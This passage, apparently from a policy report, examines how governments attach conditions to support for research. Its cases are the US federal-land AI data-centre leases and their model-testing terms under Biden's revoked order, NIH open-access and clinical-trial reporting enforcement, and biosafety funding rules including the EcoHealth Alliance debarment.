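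## United States: federal sites and the Energy Department's computers

In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, under which the Defense and Energy Departments would lease federal land to AI companies for very large data centres. In return, the companies would accept conditions on security, model testing and energy. The order provided no computing time, so it was not public compute in the strict sense, but it was aimed at the large developers that the NAIRR pilot barely reaches. President Trump revoked it six months later, before the Energy Department had invited any proposals.

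Each department was to look for at least three sites suitable for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could produce models roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. According to the Federal Register's text of *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the departments would invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and announce winners by the end of June. Construction was to begin by January 2026, and the data centres to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

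### Land, power and permits as support

The companies would have paid for almost everything, including the fair market value of the land, the environmental reviews, any new power plants and transmission lines, and the eventual dismantling of the site. The government mainly offered them speed. Biden told agencies to prioritize the sites and aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The Energy Department would find out where the grid had spare capacity, tell the winning companies, and work with transmission companies on upgrades. It would also consider buying transformers in advance to give American manufacturers a reason to make more.

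A frontier developer can benefit more from opening a data center sooner than from free computing time. A company with enough money can order chips, but it may have to wait years for a grid connection or a permit. If its chips are sitting in a warehouse, 100,000 free GPU-hours would help it little, but getting electricity a year earlier might let it release its next model before a competitor does.

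The scale is also much larger. The data centre planned for one federal site, Savannah River in South Carolina, would have a capacity of one gigawatt, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). If each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 chips, around 130 times as many as Isambard-AI has. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could together complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. The power figure is a rough assumption, and real runs rarely use a whole site, but no allocation of public compute is close to this size.

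The government's leverage to impose conditions depended on how much more a federal site offered than companies could find elsewhere. A developer with private land and a power contract could ignore the offer. Biden also directed agencies to improve permitting and grid connections across the country, so a company that refused the lease would still have received some of the help.

### What the leases would have required

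Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site and the security measures they would use. The departments would then compare applicants on 16 criteria, including financing, safety and security measures, and the effect on competition. At this stage, applicants could improve their chances by promising to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices or sign a project labour agreement, which settles terms with unions before hiring begins. But Biden did not include labour standards in the ten terms he listed for the leases, so a company with a weak labour plan could still have won.

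The main lease terms were as follows.

| Subject | Requirement | Who had to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | Companies building, owning or operating the infrastructure |
| Security | Follow federal cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards | No particular party named |
| Model testing | Sign a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Owners or operators of frontier data centres |
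| National security | Help with recurring assessments of models developed at the site, and offer the government access to them | Owners or operators of AI data centres |
| Investors | Report sources of capital, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk | All companies with a contract |
| Small firms | Plan to offer start-ups any capacity not needed for frontier training | Owners or operators of frontier data centres |
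| Chips | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the US, or plan to qualify such chips for use | Developers that both owned and operated a frontier data centre |

The security term covered model weights (parameters) that a company developed, modified, used or stored at the site. None of the published terms for Isambard-AI or the EU's gigafactories protects a trained model so directly. Read broadly, the term would have continued to protect a model trained at the site after the developer copied it to another data centre. The Commerce Department, working through the AI Safety Institute, was to choose the standards, which would have given companies more definite requirements than an instruction to keep their models secure.

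The testing term applied to models that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. It would not have applied to a model kept entirely off the site, unless the company worked on that model as part of its activities there. The evaluations would look for national-security risks and "other significant risks".

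The duty itself was weaker. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate and creates few obligations that a court would enforce. This one was to "facilitate" evaluations. Biden set no deadline for testing, no standard that a model had to pass and no requirement to wait for the results before release. If the institute had found that a model was dangerously good at hacking, the developer could still have released it without breaking this term. The recurring national-security assessments would have kept officials better informed but given them no power to block a release either.

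The order also left a gap in who had to sign. Biden allowed different companies to own a data centre, operate it and work in it, but the order's definition of the companies bound by the lease covered only those that had a contract with the government. Suppose a property company leases the land, fills a building with chips and rents them to a frontier developer. The property company signs the memorandum but has no right to show its tenant's model to the government's testers, so it would need to put the same duty in the rental agreement. This is the flow-down problem again, because the order did not expressly require the owner to pass the testing term on.

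Biden's order provided most clearly for enforcement of the hardware rules. It required the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year on protecting computing equipment at its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and the Energy Department to impose much the same rules where the law allowed. It specified no penalty for refusing an evaluation. The two departments had to include the lease terms only as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed, so the final leases might have been milder than the order.

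### The revocation and the arguments about it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025 in a single sentence of his own order on data centres, which gives no reason. According to the Federal Register's text of *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), agencies would still offer federal land to data-centre builders, but with fewer conditions, and the new order contains no terms on model testing or the protection of weights. It also provides for an initiative to give large projects more financial support than before, possibly through loans, grants, tax incentives or advance purchase agreements.

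The new order also reduced the advantage of using federal sites. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on both federal and non-federal land, so a developer with its own site could hope for faster permits without signing a federal lease.

Biden had justified his terms mainly by national security. Protecting the country, according to the Federal Register, would require evaluating and managing risks from "the powerful capabilities that future frontier AI may possess" and improving security at the laboratories that build it. He defended the energy terms separately. New data centres had to add clean power so that they would not take electricity from other users, cause shortages or increase emissions, and AI companies rather than households had to pay.

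The argument for dropping the terms was that they caused delay and burden. Trump's order promised a rapid buildout "by easing Federal regulatory burdens". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) claimed that Biden's order "would have saddled" data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

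The complaint about climate is partly justified. Biden wanted a data centre at full capacity by the end of 2027 and enough new clean power to match its use every hour, which would have been very hard in under three years. The Savannah River project will start with natural gas and move to nuclear later. Under Biden's terms, its developer would have had to capture at least 90 per cent of the gas plant's carbon dioxide or obtain enough new clean power elsewhere. The complaint about diversity is harder to match to the text, since none of the ten lease terms concerns it. The White House may have meant the labour criterion or the provisions on consulting local communities.

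Neither complaint is an argument against testing models. A testing duty could not have slowed construction much, because the site would have no models to test until the data centre was running. A company might reasonably have worried about an open-ended promise to cooperate with evaluations, particularly if its investors wanted to know how long they would take. But Trump could have removed the energy terms and kept the memorandum, which would have been a much smaller burden on companies. Biden put testing in the same order as a demanding climate policy, which made it likely that a successor who opposed the climate policy would remove both.

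The episode suggests how fragile this kind of condition can be. A president can revoke an order in a day, but a signed lease normally binds both sides until they renegotiate it or one of them has grounds to end it. Under Biden's timetable, winners could have begun applying for leases at the end of June 2025, about three weeks before the revocation. If any company had signed one in that time, the testing term might have outlasted the order. The episode is weak evidence of whether companies would have accepted the terms, because the Energy Department never offered them a lease that included them.

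### What the Energy Department asked for instead

In April 2025, the Energy Department had asked companies for ideas about 16 possible sites. The day after the revocation, it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and Savannah River (NNSA, 2025). It sought proposals for the Idaho site on 8 September, in what the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes as the first solicitation of its kind under Trump. Solicitations for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed at the end of that month, and one for Paducah in November.

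The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for land at Oak Ridge, gives the most detail about the new terms. It offers about 245 acres, partly on the site of a Manhattan Project uranium-enrichment plant. Local zoning rules do not apply to federal property there, but companies take the land as it is, arrange their own grid connection and pay for all utilities. Parts of the enrichment site have contaminated groundwater or lie on a floodplain. The offer is less generous than Biden's, which included organised help with the grid, and a developer might well prefer a clean private site that already has a power line.

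The strictest conditions concern foreign influence. Applicants must be companies organised under US law, with a place of business in the country and majority American ownership and control. Every participant except government bodies and national laboratories must disclose its foreign connections. If those connections change during the lease, the company has 15 business days to report the change. The department can require a risky person or firm to leave the project, and it can end the lease if it cannot reduce a serious risk in any other way. Companies cannot appeal its decision.

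Each applicant must also submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winner, review security throughout the lease and demand changes if it finds a problem. It may end the lease over a serious risk that nobody can fix. These continuing checks are an improvement on many of the terms attached to public compute. But the plan concerns risks "associated with the Project", meaning the data centre and its power supply, and the requirement does not mention model weights. A thorough plan would probably protect the weights while they were in the building, but the department could approve one that concentrated on fences, passwords and imported equipment.

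The department gives security little weight when it scores applications. It ranks the return to the government and the applicant's financial capability as the most important of five factors. The project plan, which covers security along with the construction schedule, water use and a dozen other subjects, is one of the two least important. Applicants must submit a security plan, but an excellent one would do little to help them beat a richer competitor.

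The general lease requirements do not oblige companies to let the government evaluate their models. The department reserves the right to enter the property, but its staff would learn almost nothing about what a model can do by visiting a data centre. The department could still introduce a testing term during negotiations, because the list allows for other requirements needed to comply with its policies. For example, if the Energy Department adopted a policy that CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, should test frontier models trained on its land, its negotiators could ask for this in the lease.

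A landlord has a large advantage over a funder of compute because a company that has built a data centre on federal land has billions of dollars tied to the site. A user of funded compute has little left to lose once training is finished. At Oak Ridge, when the lease ends, even if it ends early, the government can require the company to demolish its buildings or can keep them without paying compensation. The threat of ending the lease therefore becomes more serious after construction, just when the company starts to train models. The department expects operations to last at least ten years, which would give it plenty of time to enforce a testing duty.

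The government may be unwilling to end a lease over a missed evaluation, because doing so would shut down a facility it considers important to the economy and national security. The developer would know this and might skip the evaluation anyway. Smaller penalties, such as higher rent or a delay in approving the next phase of construction, would be more credible. They would need to be in the lease from the start, because a company with a signed contract has little reason to agree to them later.

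Loans could also give the Energy Department leverage. Its Loan Programs Office can lend up to 80 per cent of the eligible cost of a large energy project for as long as 30 years, and it monitors each project for the life of the loan. A data-centre builder that needed several billion dollars for a power plant would have a strong reason to accept extra conditions, and the office can refuse a loan or withhold money until the borrower meets them. However, companies that lease federal land below the market price may face restrictions on these loans.

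### Computing for the government

The Energy Department also hopes to get computing capacity from its new tenants. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, home of the Frontier supercomputer, wants secure, efficient infrastructure for its own computing as early as October 2028. Supporting the laboratory is one aim of the department's solicitation, but the government does not commit to buying anything. In Idaho, applicants can propose to provide computing resources or sell data and power services, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, a law firm's guide for bidders (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025).

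The department presents this as a partnership. According to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, the Oak Ridge offer is "more than a ground lease" because it could connect a company with the national laboratories. Access to their scientists might attract a developer that already has plenty of land. But if the government also wants discounted computing time from that company, it has to decide what to ask for first. Negotiators who have spent months securing chips for government scientists may be reluctant to risk the deal over a testing clause. Technology companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission create a similar difficulty because the companies are donors, as they are in the NAIRR pilot.

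### Savannah River

NNSA offered ten tracts of land at Savannah River, covering 3,103 acres. It planned to judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits (NNSA). In July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering and government-services contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre and about two gigawatts of power generation. NNSA said this was not a final award. The project still depends on successful lease negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. The evaluations presumably concern the site and its power plants rather than AI models.

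Amentum is not a frontier developer. Unless it plans to train models itself, other companies will use most of the chips, and they may have no contract with the government. Amentum's position at Savannah River is therefore close to that of the property company in the earlier example. A testing condition in Amentum's lease would achieve very little unless Amentum also had to include the same condition in every large customer's contract.

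The negotiation gives NNSA a chance to ask for this before anything is built. Amentum would probably resist if it thought a testing clause would drive customers to private data centres. NNSA could limit the clause to customers training models above a certain number of FLOP, so that it wouldn't affect most tenants. NNSA could also phase the conditions along with the lease, for example by making permission for a second building depend on how well the first building's customers had cooperated.

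## Open access and trial reporting in publicly funded research

Most public compute programmes are too new for anyone to know whether recipients keep their promises to publish, but medical research has a much longer record. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has asked its grant holders to make their papers free to read since 2005. Since 2007, US law has also required the organisations behind many clinical trials to report their results. NIH eventually withheld money from researchers who did not comply with its policy, but by late 2019 the government had apparently fined nobody under the trial law.

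### From request to requirement at NIH

NIH-funded research leads to about 80,000 papers a year. In May 2005, NIH began asking authors to put a copy of each paper in PubMed Central, its free online archive. Parthasarathy (2006), in *Instituting Change*, reported that only 4 per cent of grant holders were complying after a year. By the end of 2007, NIH had collected 19 per cent of the papers it wanted (NIH 2009). In a survey that Parthasarathy cites, 85 per cent of authors had heard of the request, but only 18 per cent said they knew a lot about it, and most were confused about which version of a paper their publisher allowed them to upload.

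Congress then told NIH to make deposit compulsory. For papers accepted for publication from 7 April 2008, authors had to submit the manuscript on acceptance, and it had to be publicly available within 12 months of publication. This was both a legal duty and a term of every grant.

| Date | What NIH did about missing papers | Share of papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Asked authors to deposit them | 19% |
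| April to August 2008 | Required deposit | 56% (estimate) |
| End of 2009 | Required deposit | 70% |
| 2012 | Required deposit | 75% |
| April 2014 | Delayed the next grant payment | 82% |

The figures for 2009 and 2012 come from Poynder's *Open Access Mandates* (2012), and he took them from documents NIH sent him. He also gives 49 per cent for the end of 2008, which is lower than NIH's own estimate for that summer, so the series is not perfectly consistent.

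Most of the improvement came before anyone is known to have lost money. NIH told Poynder that it had concentrated on outreach to institutions and publishers, and The Scientist's *NIH to Enforce OA Policy* describes the rule in those years as "only loosely enforced, if at all". But from May 2008, NIH made missing papers easy to spot by requiring researchers who cited their own NIH-funded papers in an application or progress report to give each paper's archive number. Anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to get the number, even without a formal penalty. NIH also made it easier for publishers to submit papers on an author's behalf.

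### Holding up the next payment

An NIH grant often runs for several years, but NIH releases the money in stages. To get the next stage, the grant holder submits a progress report rather than competing again. In November 2012 NIH announced that it would delay these continuation awards if any paper from the grant was missing from the archive. The change applied to awards starting on or after 1 July 2013.

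NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) describes how NIH checks compliance with its public access policy. Researchers list their papers using software that shows which ones comply. If a report includes a noncompliant paper, the system automatically emails the grant holder and asks for a reply at least two weeks before the next budget period. NIH does not process the award until it receives proof of compliance or a satisfactory explanation, such as the death of a paper's only author.

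Researchers began submitting more manuscripts before the penalty took effect. In May 2013, authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, about twice the monthly average for 2011–12, according to a Nature blog post quoted by Price (2013) in *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts*. The rate then fell but stayed above its earlier level. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*, a review of Canadian multiple sclerosis research, gives monthly averages of 5,158 submissions in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014.

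Many of the extra papers were probably old ones. The 2014 rate was nearly 23,000 submissions a year higher than in 2012, but a rise in compliance from 75 to 82 per cent of 80,000 papers accounts for only 5,600 of these. Grant recipients had a reason to submit old papers, because one overdue paper from years earlier could hold up a current grant. A funder that controls the next payment can therefore get recipients to meet overdue obligations.

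The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, did much the same. It withheld 63 payments in a year, and its compliance rate rose from 55 per cent in March 2012 to 69 per cent in April 2014, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014). The two funders started from different compliance rates, but the share of missing papers fell by a similar proportion, 28 per cent at NIH and 31 per cent at Wellcome. Neither would name the researchers it had penalised, according to the Nature report quoted in Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014), so public embarrassment is unlikely to explain much of the change.

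This is good but not conclusive evidence that withholding the next payment changes behaviour. Neither funder had a comparison group of researchers who faced no penalty. NIH compliance was already rising slowly, and in January 2013 the agency gave universities a new tool for tracking missing papers, which would have helped anyway. The surge in deposits just before the July deadline is the best reason to think that withholding money mattered.

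Delaying funding is also mild enough for a funder to do regularly. The University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance*, an undated notice to its researchers, cites an NIH statement that non-compliance had delayed funding for about 20 per cent of continuation awards. NIH could go further and end a new award under its *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award* (2025), but stopping a cancer study because one paper was missing from an archive would be far out of proportion, and researchers would know NIH was unlikely to do it.

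### How other funders compare

In 2018 the information scientists Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders in North America and Europe that had open-access rules. Roughly two thirds of the 1.3 million or so papers they examined were free to read, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. The rate was about 90 per cent for NIH and Wellcome but 23 per cent for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, according to the part of their article reproduced in Price (2018), *New Article*.

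The comparison with the social science funder is not very informative, because medical researchers were already used to public archives. Canada's main health research funder is a fairer match for NIH, and only 55 per cent of its papers were free to read in 2016. It had its own archive, which closed in 2018 because few people used it and it cost too much to run. According to *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research*, only NIH and Wellcome, of the 12 funders, required deposit in a particular archive. Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that the funders with low open access rates enforced their rules less and gave researchers less practical support.

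Their study cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of a good archive, since NIH and Wellcome had both. They also counted a paper as open if it was free to read anywhere, including on a journal's website, so their 90 per cent for NIH is not directly comparable with the earlier 82 per cent.

### The current NIH policy

NIH has since tightened the rule. Manuscripts that journals accept from 1 July 2025 must be publicly available as soon as the journal publishes the article. NIH brought this start date forward from the end of 2025, according to the University of Iowa's *Notice of Updated Effective Date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy*.

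The duty has no end date, so it covers a paper that appears years after the grant has finished. By then NIH has no continuation award to delay. Under *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024), it may instead consider non-compliance in future funding decisions about the researcher's institution. This helps because a large university nearly always wants another NIH grant, even if the researcher has retired.

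NIH also obtains a right to publish the manuscript when the recipient accepts the money. An author who later signs a contract with a journal cannot transfer that right. Publishers can still make compliance difficult. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, an article in PLOS Medicine, reports that some large commercial publishers have moved to eliminate the free route, which leaves authors in those journals to pay for open access. Researchers often have to sort out the conflicting demands themselves.

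### Reporting the results of clinical trials

The trial reporting law is a regulation rather than a funding condition. It applies to the sponsor (the organisation that starts and controls the trial), whoever pays for the trial. NIH also makes reporting a condition of its clinical trial grants, but the best-known compliance figures measure only compliance with the law.

Those figures come from *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020). Under the law, sponsors of certain trials must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry, within a year of collecting the last measurement of the main outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials this covered, until detailed rules took effect in 2017. The first results under the new rules were due in January 2018.

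DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry of 316,342 trials in September 2019 and used its data fields to identify trials that the law covered and whose results were already due. They excluded doubtful cases and trials with official permission to report late. Of the 4,209 trials that remained, 1,722 (41 per cent) had reported on time and 2,686 (64 per cent) had reported at all. The median time to submission was 424 days, about two months over the limit, and many of the late trials missed the deadline by only a little.

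The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of a fine or any other enforcement action. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted sponsors to comply voluntarily, without legal action.

Missing trial results were as easy to find as NIH's missing papers. DeVito and colleagues ran a public website, updated daily, that identified every overdue trial and its sponsor. Yet the share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. Visibility alone does not seem to have been enough to make sponsors report on time, although compliance might have been even worse without the website.

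Some sponsors probably failed to report on time because they lacked staff or experience. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials were about 12 times those for the quarter with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31 per cent.

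Enforcement probably does not explain the whole gap between the NIH policy and the trial law. Uploading a finished manuscript takes much less work than preparing tables of trial results, and a sponsor may prefer not to report a disappointing result. DeVito and colleagues expected fines to improve compliance, but they could not test this because the FDA had not imposed any. Their data also cover sponsors' behavior only up to 2019.

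### What carries over to AI models

A compute funder could copy NIH's automatic check quite easily. The funder knows who received an allocation, and it could ask each team to name the models, datasets and test results it expects to produce. The next progress report would then need a working link for each one. The check would be less reliable than it is for papers, because a project can fail to produce a model worth keeping. A team could also upload an earlier or weaker model instead of its best one, whereas anyone can compare a paper's archived manuscript with the version in the journal.

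It also matters which event triggers the duty to report. NIH's rule applies once a journal accepts a paper, so a researcher who never writes up an awkward result has not broken it. Under the trial law, the deadline is counted from when researchers have collected the data, regardless of the results. The trial law is a better model for safety tests. A developer could register the planned tests before training and then have to report the results by a fixed date, even if they were embarrassing. Isambard-AI's users promise to disseminate "useful results" but have no deadline, so it is hard to establish that a report is late.

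NIH's software can confirm that a paper is in the archive without anyone judging the research. If a compute funder relied on a similar check, a developer could pass it by running an easy safety test and reporting it on time, even if the result was worthless. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov review the quality of submissions before posting them, and a compute funder would need people who could do the same for tests of AI models.

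The main difference between trained models and papers is how much the recipient loses by publishing them. Scientists generally want people to read their work, so they lose little by depositing a manuscript. A company that publishes its model's weights may be giving its main asset to competitors. NIH's compliance rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how academic teams might respond to a similar rule, but companies would probably resist much more strongly.

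Withholding the next allocation could also lead a team that needs more GPU-hours to publish a dangerous model just to clear its record. To avoid this, the funder could follow NIH in allowing for a satisfactory explanation, and release the next allocation if it accepts the team's documented safety reason for keeping the weights private.

Training data probably needs its own rules, since it may contain personal information or other people's copyrighted work. NIH's public access policy covers only publications, and a separate policy from 2023 covers data, according to the UC Santa Cruz University Library's *NIH Revised Public Access Policy Moved Up to July 1, 2025*. If a team starts from someone else's model, the original developer's licence may forbid it to release the result, a problem similar to the one NIH authors have with publishers.

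NIH's main advantage in enforcing its conditions is that its researchers expect further funding, whereas a start-up may need a public computer only once. Universities are easier to influence than start-ups because they have many research teams. If a compute funder held the whole university responsible for each laboratory's compliance, as NIH does, colleagues waiting for GPU-hours would press a laboratory to provide its missing model even after it had finished with the computer.

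## Biosafety rules tied to research funding

The United States has used conditions on research grants to control dangerous biological research since the 1970s. Federal regulations cover anyone who possesses listed agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax. But no general law requires every laboratory to get permission before making a pathogen more dangerous, and most of the other rules apply only to laboratories that take federal money or belong to an institution that does. Unlike NIH's open-access policy, which applies to finished work, biosafety conditions can stop an experiment before it starts.

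### The NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried about accidentally creating a new disease and asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until scientists had agreed on precautions. In 1976, NIH issued its Guidelines for this work, known as recombinant DNA research. Congress considered bills to impose similar rules on everyone but passed none.

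Each institution covered by the Guidelines has a biosafety committee that reviews nearly all of its recombinant DNA research. The riskiest experiments, such as deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug, need approval from both NIH and the committee before they begin. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure which category their experiment falls into to register it anyway. Refusing a project before it starts wastes no one's work.

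Once an organisation receives NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research, the Guidelines apply to all such research there, including privately funded projects, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. For example, if a university has one NIH grant for editing genes in yeast, a team there that engineers viruses with a drug company's money must also follow the Guidelines.

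According to training slides from Nova Southeastern University, the rules apply this broadly because biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it. A microbe that escapes from a privately funded laboratory can infect people as easily as one from a grant-funded laboratory. Institution-wide coverage also makes the rules harder to refuse, because a university that wanted to exempt one laboratory would have to give up NIH support for this kind of research everywhere on campus.

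### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. It only withheld federal money, so a laboratory with private funding could continue.

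The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such projects individually. HHS would consider the risks before deciding whether to fund research likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that could cause a pandemic.

Reviewers can judge a proposal only by what they expect the experiment to produce. In one grant, NIH therefore added a condition that would apply if the results were more dangerous than expected.

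### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, received a five-year NIH grant in 2014 to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. It passed part of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), NIH asked whether EcoHealth's plan to combine parts of different coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIH if any grew much faster than expected.

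NIH let the work continue and wrote a similar promise into the grant. If a combined virus grew more than "1 log" (ten times) above its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The safety condition was well designed in many ways, because it set a numerical limit and required action while the research was still going on.

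NIH was less careful about keeping the term in place. It mistakenly left the term out of the fourth-year award notice, issued in May 2017. In the next notice, NIH restored a weaker version, under which EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately but no longer had to stop the experiments automatically.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The grant's fifth year ended |
| September 2019 | EcoHealth's report on that year fell due |
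| August 2021 | EcoHealth submitted the report |
| October 2021 | NIH questioned an experiment that might have passed the limit |
| November 2021 and January 2022 | NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks |
| August 2022 | NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant |
| September 2023 | HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years |
| May 2024 | HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding |
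| January 2025 | HHS debarred EcoHealth until May 2029 |

If the experiment took place in the fifth year, NIH learned of it more than two years after that year ended, and only because EcoHealth eventually sent in its report. HHS mentions no reminder to EcoHealth before the summer of 2021. The HHS inspector general concluded in 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth monitored the awards effectively.

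EcoHealth denied hiding anything and told NIH that it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought they probably described different experiments. The notebooks might have settled the question, but EcoHealth did not have them. It forwarded NIH's requests to the Wuhan institute and received no answer. NIH's terms were supposed to apply to the institute too, but NIH then found that EcoHealth's agreement with it lacked the right of access to records that federal rules required.

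Even if EcoHealth was right about the experiment, it might still have broken the rule. Investigators for a House of Representatives subcommittee argued that mentioning a result in an annual report does not count as immediate notification. However, NIH had left the term out of the fourth year's award notice. HHS considered the condition to apply throughout, and NIH had also included it in a 2016 letter, but EcoHealth could fairly have complained that NIH had made the rule harder to follow.

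EcoHealth's explanation for the late report was much weaker. It claimed that NIH's computer system had locked it out. NIH examined the system's records and found that EcoHealth had not been locked out and had logged in on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, had written in an October 2021 email that the organisation assumed it no longer needed to file the report because NIH had renewed the grant.

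When HHS suspended EcoHealth, the nonprofit said "We disagree strongly with the decision" and promised to refute every allegation, according to Axios' *HHS cuts off funds to COVID research nonprofit* (2024). By January 2025 it had dismissed Daszak, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised not to conduct or fund any research on recombinant viruses. HHS decided these changes came too late to be convincing and imposed a five-year debarment, counted from the suspension, although the maximum is normally three years.

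HHS based its decision on EcoHealth's reporting, record-keeping and honesty. It did not find that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Democratic staff on the subcommittee concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic, but they also criticised the organisation's conduct.

The suspension did nothing to control the virus experiment, which had ended years earlier, but it still mattered to EcoHealth because the organisation had three other NIH grants, which Axios valued at $2.6 million. HHS observed that EcoHealth seemed to take the concerns seriously only once it faced exclusion. Debarment can therefore influence an organisation that wants more public money, even long after the disputed work has ended.

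### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

A stricter federal policy on dangerous biological research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He gave them 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

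Trump also ordered agencies to put new terms in every life-science grant and research contract. Under the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a recipient must certify that it does not run, join or fund dangerous gain-of-function work or risky foreign research that breaks the rules. HHS or another funder may attribute a grant holder's violation to their employer. Penalties include immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving life-science grants.

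Recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording is meant to bring false certifications within the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A court could decide that a minor breach was not material. But recipients risk more than losing future grants, so the condition could deter an organisation that never plans to apply again.

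The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, the government may fund it after an independent federal body has reviewed it and recommended safeguards.

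Some of the new rules address problems that arose with EcoHealth. Researchers must stop work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and report it within 24 hours. Before applying for a grant, they must state in writing whether the policy covers their project, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. But after funding begins, the researcher's own institution does most of the monitoring. An audit of the original application would probably not have uncovered an unexpected result in the fifth year of a grant.

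The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas some earlier rules used a fixed list. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes this change. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list can cover everything biologists might do. But researchers and officials then have to decide what counts as serious harm to society, and they may disagree.

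Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks officials could apply the policy either too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research generally. The same report describes 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These suspensions suggest that vague safety conditions can delay useful work, though some of the projects may have carried real risks.

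The policy was only partly in place in late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. The existing suspensions remain in force until agencies have issued the guidance and the new review system is ready.

### Privately funded laboratories

The 2026 policy uses institution-wide coverage more cautiously than the NIH Guidelines do. An institution with federal life-science funding must assess all of its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report potentially dangerous privately funded projects to its main federal funder every year. But the funding ban applies only to federal money, and the government merely encourages institutions to stop dangerous work funded by others.

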